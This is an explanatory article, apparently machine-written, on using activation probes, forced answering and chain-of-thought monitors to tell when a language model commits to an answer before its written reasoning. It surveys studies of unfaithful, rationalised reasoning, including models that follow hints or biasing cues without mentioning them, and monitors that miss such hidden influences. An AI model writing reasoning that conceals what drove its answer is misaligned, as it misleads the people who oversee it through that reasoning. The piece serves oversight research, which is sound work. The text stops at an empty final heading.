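# Detecting a language model's committed answer before it is written: activation probes and chain-of-thought monitors

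## The basic concepts: written reasoning, committed answers, probes and monitors

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. It usually does better on hard problems if it writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before its final answer. People can read this reasoning as an account of how the model reached the answer, but the account may be misleading, because the model can have a committed answer before it writes anything. A committed answer is one that the model has settled on internally and that further reasoning will not change. Researchers look for committed answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers the model computes as it runs, and with monitors, which are other language models that read the chain of thought.

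Suppose two models are asked which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter and (D) Saturn. Both write that the giant planets spin faster than the rocky ones, that Saturn turns once in about ten and a half hours and Jupiter in a little under ten, and that the answer is therefore C. The first model was still undecided between Jupiter and Saturn after the remark about giant planets, and settled on C only once it had written the two figures. The second model had settled on C as soon as it had processed the question, and would have given the same answer if its reasoning had been cut short or left out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) calls the first kind of reasoning computation and the second rationalisation, a distinction taken from Emmons and colleagues (2025).

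The two models write identical text, so a reader cannot tell them apart, and any verdict the reader gives on this reasoning will be wrong for one of them.

Suppose that the second model chose C because the prompt mentioned a professor who favours C. The astronomy in its written reasoning then didn't determine its answer, and on a question where the professor is mistaken, the same habit produces a wrong answer with an equally sober justification. Developers rely on such reasoning for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading laboratories already use monitors to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, called the possibility of such monitoring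 a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. If the written reasoning omits the decisive influence, a monitor with access only to that text can't observe the influence directly and has to infer it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Activations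 is the general term for numbers of this sort.

Each token has its own residual stream. Information moves between these streams through attention, the part of a layer that copies it from earlier tokens to later ones. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and during generation each pass produces one new token. The model can answer some questions in a single pass, but others take more steps than one pass can perform, so the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them.

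The last token of the prompt is a natural place to look for an early answer, because attention may have gathered information from the whole question by that position and the model has not yet written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read the residual stream at this token, which in their prompts is the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:".

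### Probes and monitors

To build a probe, researchers run the model on several hundred questions and store the activation vector at a chosen token and layer. They label each vector with the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong, so the probe is trained to predict what the model will say. They then fit a simple rule that separates the labels. This rule is often a direction in activation space, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more likely a "yes" answer is. Finally, they test the rule on questions that were not used to fit it.

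A good score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the model uses the information. For example, a probe might predict the answer well from the topic of the question or from facts that imply the answer.

A monitor reads a model's written reasoning and needs no access to its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a question and the first part of another model's reasoning, then asked whether that reasoning had reached a final answer. The monitor could name one of the four options or reply "N/A". Without the "N/A" option, it might have solved the question itself, and its own answer would have been counted as the one it found in the text. Other monitors are used to detect different things, such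 as cheating on a programming task, and a monitor that does well at one may do badly at another.

### How to read an AUC

Many detectors give a score rather than a yes or no. The usual measure of how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

Suppose a probe scores six responses. The model's final answer was "yes" in three of them, and these positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The three negatives score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 is above all three negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 are each above every negative except the one at 0.8. The positive therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation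 gives 1.0.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.78. It therefore doesn't determine where to set an alarm threshold or how many alarms will be false. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches every positive and flags one in three negatives. At those rates, a batch of 100 responses containing one positive would set off about 34 alarms, 33 of them false.

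Cox and colleagues trained probes on five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 on most of the four yes-or-no tasks. On logical deduction, the task where written reasoning raised accuracy most, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

### Decodable, settled, unfaithful, unmonitorable

A high AUC before the first word of reasoning shows that the answer was already readable from the model's activations. On its own, it doesn't show that the model had decided, that the reasoning is a sham, or that reading it is useless for oversight. These are four different properties, so each further inference needs its own evidence.

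- An answer is decodable early if a probe can read it from the activations, better than by chance, before the reasoning is complete.
- It is settled early if the model has a committed answer by then, which more reasoning would not change.
- Reasoning is unfaithful if it does not reflect what produced the answer.
- Reasoning is unmonitorable if a reader cannot detect from it the behaviour of interest.

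They can occur together, which is how the confusion arises. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the term "New World Order" that mostly calls for recall. Their probe assigned over 90% probability to option B from the end of the prompt onwards. The model, DeepSeek-R1, still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

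In a second case from the same work, the answer was decodable but not settled. The model had to give the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's prediction favoured B, which fits the older Python 2, and its probability rose to 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Stopping the model at 90% would have produced an answer that it was about to drop. There was nothing wrong with the written reasoning, which showed the change of mind as it happened.

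An answer can also be settled early while the reasoning is entirely candid. For example, the second planet model could have written, "I remember this one, it's Jupiter. A quick check of the others." The answer would be fixed from the start, and a monitor could detect this because the text gives the answer's true source. A probe may still miss the early answer if it is the wrong kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance along the reasoning of their large models, while probes that pooled many tokens succeeded.

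Reasoning can be unfaithful even when the model doesn't commit to an answer early. For example, a model might work out a repair to a program over many tokens, then write an account of a different route to the same repair. If that unfaithful account also states a plan to delete a failing test, a monitor that checks for deleted tests can still detect the plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which it says depends on whether the incriminating reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read.

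Bürger and colleagues measured a case in which reasoning was hard to monitor even though the model had not committed to an answer early. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sort thyroid patients into ten diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model, made to answer without reasoning, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%, which in their view rules out rationalisation of an answer it already had. Then they removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and sampled new reasoning. The fall in correct diagnoses sets a lower bound on how many of the original ones depended on that attribute. For example, if the rate drops from 50% to 40%, at least a fifth of them did. For the patient's sex the bound averaged 19%, yet sex almost never appeared as a consideration in the reasoning. When the researchers introduced it only after the answer had settled, they got about 7% of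 the full effect, so most of the influence seems to have worked through the reasoning as the model wrote it. The reasoning was presumably also unfaithful, since it left out something that affected the diagnosis, so the case separates poor monitorability only from early commitment.

Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven models cues that took some decoding. The models tended to write out the decoding, even when they could have done it silently in one forward pass. But when a hint stated an answer outright, models often followed it without mentioning it.

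*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between unfaithful and unmonitorable reasoning by testing for both. In the first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed program code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the step of identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence, though thin (p = 0.051), that the stated step helped to produce the verdict. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim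 that null characters embedded in a string caused a buffer overflow. No such overflow can occur, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the task was feasible and the jury was a poor monitor.

In the second study, the prompt cited an expert who endorsed a wrong option, and the monitor correctly identified whether the model had given in to the expert in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism for the effect failed, so the faithfulness of the reasoning is neither verified nor refuted. A rule that used only the final answer also classified all 22 cases correctly, so the monitor's success depends less on the reasoning than it might seem.

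Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, or vice versa. They want anyone making a claim about oversight to list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Neither study is large, and the first gives only partial evidence of faithfulness, but the argument needs little more evidence because a monitor can fail at a hard judgement even when the written reasoning is faithful, and can succeed by reading only the answer.

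### History: from the text to the activations

The earlier experiments examined only the models' inputs and outputs. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts and observed how the answers changed. As Cox and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues describe the result, the models justified the biased answers with convincing reasoning that did not mention the cue.

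In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and checked whether the model still gave the answer it had reached with the full text. In other runs, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Lanham and colleagues argued that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed has more ways to be unfaithful, though it may still be faithful, and that reasoning that shapes the answer may also be unfaithful.

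Since 2025, researchers have shifted from studying the text to studying the activations, keeping the older tests as a check. The newer studies also compare the two sources of evidence directly. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), for example, reports that a probe applied before the first reasoning token detected rationalised answers about as well as a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the complete reasoning.

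## Defining and labelling a committed answer

A probe learns to predict its labels, so a probe trained on final answers detects answers rather than commitment. Researchers have to construct a label for commitment, because a transcript doesn't show when an answer became fixed.

### Three things a label can record

The simplest label is the model's final answer, which Cox and colleagues used for their yes-or-no questions. They randomized the order of the two lettered options and converted each letter back into "yes" or "no", so that the probe would learn the answer rather than the letter. If a probe predicts this label early, the answer was already decodable, but it was not necessarily settled.

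Even this label can be wrong if a token limit cuts off responses before the model answers. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) measured how often an open-weight model settled on a wrong answer, at first with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. When the model reasoned before answering, the measured rate was 45 to 95%, depending on the condition, which suggested that reasoning helped. But 31 of the 35 responses counted as "no commitment" had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85 to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

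A more demanding label marks the point after which the model favoured its eventual answer and never switched. This is closer to the ordinary sense of "committed", but researchers have to measure the preference at many points and can assign the label only after the response is complete. The label is evidence that the rest of the reasoning didn't change the favoured answer, but it doesn't explain why the model favoured that answer.

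Researchers can also label influence, meaning whether the answer would have been different without some feature of the prompt. For example, they run the same question with and without a hint and compare the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%, although the written reasoning never mentioned the order. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues (2025), like Turpin and colleagues before them, found that models often followed hints that their reasoning didn't mention.

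A label of this kind supports the claim that the hint influenced the answer, but it doesn't show when the model committed to that answer. The hint may have fixed the answer before the model wrote its first word, or it may have biased the reasoning as the model wrote it, as the patient's sex seems to have done in the thyroid cases of Bürger and colleagues. Models also usually choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs of an identical prompt can end in different answers. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of influence, and researchers need several samples of each version of the prompt.

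### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Behavioural tests look only at the answers a model gives. The crudest of them compares accuracy with and without written reasoning. To measure accuracy without it, Cox and colleagues told their models to answer directly and removed the reasoning from the four worked examples in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction fell from 89.6% to 65.4%. In the Anachronisms task, the model decides whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Gemma's accuracy on this task barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.4%, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored higher without reasoning (77.6%) than with it (67.2%).

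If reasoning doesn't improve a model's accuracy, the model may have had its answer beforehand, or the reasoning may have spoiled as many answers as it corrected. A removal test can distinguish these cases because it checks whether each answer changes when the reasoning is removed. For each of 20 pairs of model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis ("...") and had it answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

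Because the questions have only two possible answers, a model with no early answer would still match its original answer half the time by guessing. A change rate of 20% is therefore compatible with having no early answer on 40% of the questions, though 15 of the 20 pairs had change rates of 10% or less. The sample also contained only correct answers, so it can't show whether wrong answers form early too.

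The wording of the prompt also matters. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% without, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on the reasoning. Yet the ellipsis prompt changed none of the 50 answers. Cox and colleagues note that this prompt kept the reasoning in its worked examples, which probably made the questions easier to answer directly.

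In the substitution test, the model receives reasoning that points the other way. GPT-5 edited each model's own reasoning with small changes, such as a negation or a swapped word, until it implied the opposite answer. It had instructions not to state that answer. The results differed sharply from those of removal:

| Task | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
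|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On Anachronisms, the models mostly kept their answers when they had no reasoning and mostly gave them up when they had wrong reasoning. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms before the reasoning but is "held defeasibly", meaning contrary reasoning can still override it. They treat removing the reasoning as the direct test of whether an answer forms early, and whether reasoning can override the answer as a separate question.

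If a committed answer is one that no further reasoning would change, most of the Anachronisms answers are not committed. The word is easier to defend if it means only that the model's own further reasoning would not change the answer, since a model that favours an answer may rarely argue against it. By that definition, the answer is committed in normal use, even though someone could change it by editing the text. "Formed early" is a safer description of what Cox and colleagues measured, because neither of their tests followed an answer through the model's own unedited reasoning.

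### Forced answering

Forced answering, the cut-off test of Lanham and colleagues, tracks the answer through the reasoning by making the model answer at successive points. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Early Answering" for cases in which a model has an answer before it generates its reasoning, and tracks how the model's confidence changes as it reasons. The reasoning appeared unnecessary in a significant number of cases, and this was related to how few steps the task required. Many responses also had a correct final answer but errors in the reasoning, so a correct answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

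*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model first writes its full reasoning, which the researchers split into sentences. They then give the model the question with none of the sentences, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. Each time, they add the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of a final answer, then record the model's answer and its confidence. Reasoning that is 50 sentences long therefore takes 51 runs.

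A model interrupted during its reasoning will give an answer even if it hasn't committed to one, so Scalena and colleagues set a confidence threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence after its full reasoning. If those values are 0.3 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.6. A step is labelled "no-guess" if the model's confidence at that step is at or below the threshold. If its confidence is higher, the step is a "final-guess" when the answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, and a "mid-guess" when it doesn't. The labels require no human annotation and don't depend on whether the answer is correct.

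The sample does depend on correctness, however. Scalena and colleagues dropped every response in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The dropped responses are the ones most likely to have had a settled answer from the start. The remaining responses can show when an answer settles in cases where reasoning helps, but not how often answers settle before any reasoning.

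Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a looser rule in *Drop the Act*. They interrupt the model with the instruction "Stop reasoning now. Based on what you have written above, give your final answer". They place the commitment point at the first interruption that yields the correct answer, and label every later step redundant. A lucky guess therefore counts as commitment, and a model guessing at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. A model that settles on a wrong answer at the outset never counts as committed, and its reasoning receives a redundancy score of zero by convention. Parekh and Goyal say that their label captures only whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, not whether the steps are logically valid or caused the answer.

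*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a correct forced answer counts only if every later one is also correct. On its arithmetic problems, the models often answered correctly straight from the prompt, then did worse when interrupted partway through the reasoning, and their answers became stable only near the end. The looser rule would therefore count many of these responses as committed before the first word.

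### A definition based on continuation probabilities

A model that always picks its most probable next token cannot be tested for commitment by stopping it partway, letting it continue and checking whether it reaches the same answer. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, such a model will reproduce exactly the text it wrote before, so it reaches the same answer from every stopping point, including those where no answer was settled.

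Zhang and colleagues instead compute the preference from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations. They fix a finite set of answers, here "yes" and "no", and list the phrases that would express each one, such as "Verdict: yes". At each point in the response they calculate the probability that the model would continue with each phrase, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and adding up the phrases that express the same answer. The preference, written δ, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals:

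δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ favours "yes", a negative one favours "no", and zero is an even split. Three further quantities follow from it.

- The onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text.
- The commitment time is the earliest point before the onset at which the model favours its eventual answer with |δ| at or above a threshold, provided that the favoured answer doesn't switch between then and the onset. The main threshold is 2, which corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12.
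- The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset.

Suppose a model has to say whether 12 + 7 + 9 + 8 is even. It writes out its working, and the verdict "yes" becomes readable at step 6. The probabilities at the five earlier steps are invented:

| Step | P("Verdict: yes") | P("Verdict: no") | Share for "yes" | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
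| 3 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.85 | 1.73 |

At step 1 the two phrases have a combined probability of only 2%, because the model is far more likely to continue with its working. The definition uses only the ratio between them, which is nine to one, so δ is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. That is above the threshold, but step 1 doesn't count because the preference switches to "no" at step 2. "Yes" stays ahead from step 3 onwards, but the margin at step 3 is too small. Step 4 is the first to meet every condition, so it is the commitment time, and the lead is 6 − 4 = 2 steps. The drop to 1.73 at step 5 makes no difference, because after the commitment time the favoured answer only has to stay the same.

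The forced-answering rules would give different commitment points for the same response. If the forced answer at each step were the favoured one, the commitment point would be step 1 under Parekh and Goyal's rule, because the correct answer first appears there, and step 3 under the rule that allows no later mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 352 short problems. Most asked whether a sum of four numbers was even, and the rest asked which of two sums was larger. The model had to fill in a five-line template ending in the verdict, which appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens. The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in the three versions of the even-or-odd task and 31 in the comparison task. A few long leads raised the even-or-odd averages; the medians were only 9 or 10 tokens. In a rerun with stricter control of the output format,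 the average leads shrank to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens.

The shortest of these leads are hard to interpret as hidden commitment. In the main even-or-odd template, the line before the verdict already gives the parity as "even" or "odd", so a person reading along would know the answer a few tokens before the program that looks for "yes" or "no" finds it. A lead of three or four tokens may only be the distance between those two lines. The 31-token lead in the comparison task is more interesting because it means the preference stabilised near the start of the response.

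The measure tracks what the model will answer, whether or not the answer is correct. In eight of the model's wrong responses on the comparison task, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it. The measure also depends on which phrases are scored. In one version of the task, scoring the bare labels instead of whole answer lines changed the favoured answer at 11% of the points Zhang and colleagues compared.

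The definition can be applied only after the response is finished, because it depends on the eventual answer and on there being no later switches. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that could run during generation, stopping once |δ| reached 2 and the last three measurements favoured the same answer. On the even-or-odd problems, it picked the eventual answer 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In the rerun, rules tuned on other responses to the same task picked it 89 to 100% of the time, but most of them stopped only when the response was at least 65% complete.

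### When the model copies the answer from the text

When researchers give a model a finished piece of reasoning, the text often ends with a line like "The answer is 24", which the model may just repeat. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls this a format confound. It affects corruption tests, in which researchers put errors into part of the reasoning and treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of how much that part matters.

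Garcia worked with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When he corrupted the final third of the reasoning, Qwen 2.5 3B lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, which would normally suggest that the decisive computation happens there. He then removed the answer line, left the rest of the reasoning in place and corrupted the final third again. The loss was 4 points. In another experiment he varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, with 300 problems in each condition:

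| Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The model depended heavily on the reasoning text, but mostly on its last line. Corrupting the rest had little effect on the answer as long as that line was right. A researcher who saw only the left-hand column might wrongly conclude that the model had settled its answer before the reasoning and ignored the text. The position of the line also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the reasoning, and in 2% when it was in a header before the question.

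In Garcia's tests, the effect is weaker in larger models. Qwen 2.5 32B still answered 94% of problems correctly when given correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. The confound is therefore a serious concern for the small open models on which most commitment studies rely. Garcia didn't test any of the largest commercial models. He recommends first checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, then recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end of the text separately.

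Cox and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem by having GPT-5 remove any statement of the conclusion from the reasoning before altering it. But an altered premise can come very close to an answer. If the premise is that iPhones existed in 1945, the model has only a small step left to reach "no anachronism". How a model responds to reasoning it didn't write may also reveal little about how it reaches answers when it writes its own. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Across eight model configurations and three datasets, models given a finished rationale did nearly as well when its sentences were shuffled, so they can't have depended much on the order of the argument.

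Garcia also ran forced answering on reasoning that Qwen 2.5 3B wrote itself, using 200 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was about 0.02 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.27 after three, and it reached 0.56 only with the complete reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step. So although the model relied on the answer line when given a finished text, it mostly worked out its own answers as it wrote. These figures count only correct answers, so they would not detect early commitment to a wrong answer, but they do rule out early commitment to the right one on most of these problems.

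An earlier study of synthetic arithmetic, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), used probes and similarly found that the models tended to compute both intermediate and final answers after the reasoning had begun. The paper notes that the result may differ on tasks simple enough that the model doesn't need written reasoning.

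## Training a probe on the activations before the first reasoning token

A pre-generation probe predicts the model's answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Unlike forced answering, it does not require interrupting the model. Such a probe is easy to train, but a high score is harder to interpret because many features of a question can help predict the answer a model will give.

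### The procedure

1. Collect answers. Give the model a set of questions, let it reason to the end and record its final answer to each. Discard responses with no readable answer.
2. Save the activations. For each question, store the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one vector per layer.
3. Split the vectors by the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.
4. Fit a rule that separates the groups, with a separate probe for each layer.
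5. Choose a layer by comparing the probes on training questions held back from the fitting.
6. Test the chosen probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

In the second step, *Before the Choice* (2026) saved 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers for each prompt from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, or about a third of a million numbers per prompt. With so many numbers and only a few hundred questions, a classifier can easily find patterns that hold by accident, so the last two steps need fresh questions. The researchers also checked that the vectors were saved correctly by running exact replays and confirming that the stored vectors still led to the model's original choice between A and B.

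Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last prompt token is the same whatever the model writes afterwards. Researchers can therefore compute it after the response is finished. Two runs of one prompt also share this vector, even if random sampling leads them to different answers, so no probe on it can predict which run will end in which answer. An AUC near 1.0 therefore implies that the prompt almost determines the answer. The model may still need to write out a long calculation that gives the same result every time, so a high AUC doesn't show that the answer forms early. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) accounts for the randomness by training on several responses to each prompt. Its predictor forecasts the average activation of the answer and how much that activation varies between runs.

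### The difference-of-means probe

Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest probes. They averaged the activations for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the second average from the first:

w = (mean "yes" activation) − (mean "no" activation)

The result, w, is the direction that leads from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". They scored each new activation x by its cosine similarity to w, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

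score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

The dot product x · w multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. |x| and |w| are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the "yes" activations are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the "no" activations are (−1, 2) and (−1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (−1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (5, 0). A new activation at (2, 2) has a dot product with w of 2 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 10. The new activation has length 2.83 and w has length 5, so the score is 10 / (2.83 × 5), or 0.71.

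| Activation | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | yes | 0.95 |
| (5, 1) | yes | 0.98 |
| (−1, 2) | no | −0.45 |
| (−1, 0) | no | −1.00 |
| (2, 2) | to be predicted | 0.71 |

The new score is much closer to the "yes" scores, so the prediction is "yes".

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so shifting every activation by the same amount can change how they rank. If all four training points moved two units to the right, w would still be (5, 0), but the "no" point now at (1, 0) would score 1.00, higher than either "yes" point. Subtracting the overall average from every activation before scoring restores the correct order in this example.

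Other studies fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry of the vector and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It can find a useful direction that the difference of means misses, but it is also more likely to overfit a small training set. Both methods use a single direction, so they may miss an answer that the activations encode non-linearly.

### Results on yes-or-no questions

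Cox and colleagues tested five small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. Each of the four tasks had 500 training and 500 test questions. The table shows the AUC of the best layer's probe. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, shows the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

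| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average gain from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 9.7 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 9.4 |

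They picked each layer by its AUC on the test questions, so the reported AUCs are probably a little too high. This matters little for a score of 0.99 but somewhat more for one of 0.69.

Every model has its lowest score on Logical Deduction, where the model must work out the order of several objects. Scores on the other three tasks range from 0.81 to 1.00. Cox and colleagues expected this difference because written reasoning helps most on Logical Deduction, and the models presumably compute many of their answers there while writing.

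The Sports results fit this explanation less well. Reasoning raised accuracy on Sports almost as much as on Logical Deduction, yet the average AUC was 0.91 on Sports and 0.75 on Logical Deduction. The results within Logical Deduction don't fit it either. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B was right on only 62% of these two-option questions, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, and a probe can't predict a guess that depends on random sampling. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the answer forms during the reasoning or that it never becomes very stable.

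Cox and colleagues also examined what the directions represent. They applied to each direction the matrix that turns a model's last activation into scores for possible next tokens, and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For Anachronisms, these included words such as "impossible". They conclude that the probe finds a general concept, such as impossibility, from which the answer follows, rather than a feature that stands for "my answer is A". However, the lists are noisy, and for Gemma 2 2B on the same task they include "fortawesome" and "amsmath", which have no obvious connection to anachronisms.

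### Reasoning models and tool calls

The same method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models on the other three tasks, and steering the model along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to reach good answers after long written deliberation, and Cox and colleagues suggest that these models mostly decide on their answers during that written reasoning.

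Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much stronger early signals in reasoning models making a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool. The models received a request and a list of available tools, such as a weather lookup. The main tests used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. One benchmark, When2Call, includes requests that the model should answer directly, requests that lack necessary information and requests that none of the tools can fulfil.

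The researchers labelled each example with what the model actually did and trained logistic regressions on the activations just before the first reasoning token. The AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. GPT-OSS 20B's behavior was also highly predictable early on in their supplementary tests. Reasoning models can therefore have early signals, and whether they do seems to depend heavily on the task. The request often makes it obvious whether to call a weather tool, but finding the order of five objects on a shelf takes some reasoning.

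Even here, the predicted decision may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end over 80% of the time.

*Committed Before Reasoning*, a preliminary study from July 2026, tried to read an early answer without training a probe for the task. It used one question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. The study then applied an activation oracle to 22 of the responses. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.

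Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. But many of the responses already contained reasoning by then. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16, and the difference from the unrelated prompts could easily be chance. The increase from 6 to 10 was not statistically significant either.

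The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. In a check where it was given the activations of the recommendation itself, it got 2 of 16 right when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 of 16 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive". The study is better evidence that the model strongly tends to answer "walk" than that it commits to this answer before reasoning.

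### Which arithmetic steps come first

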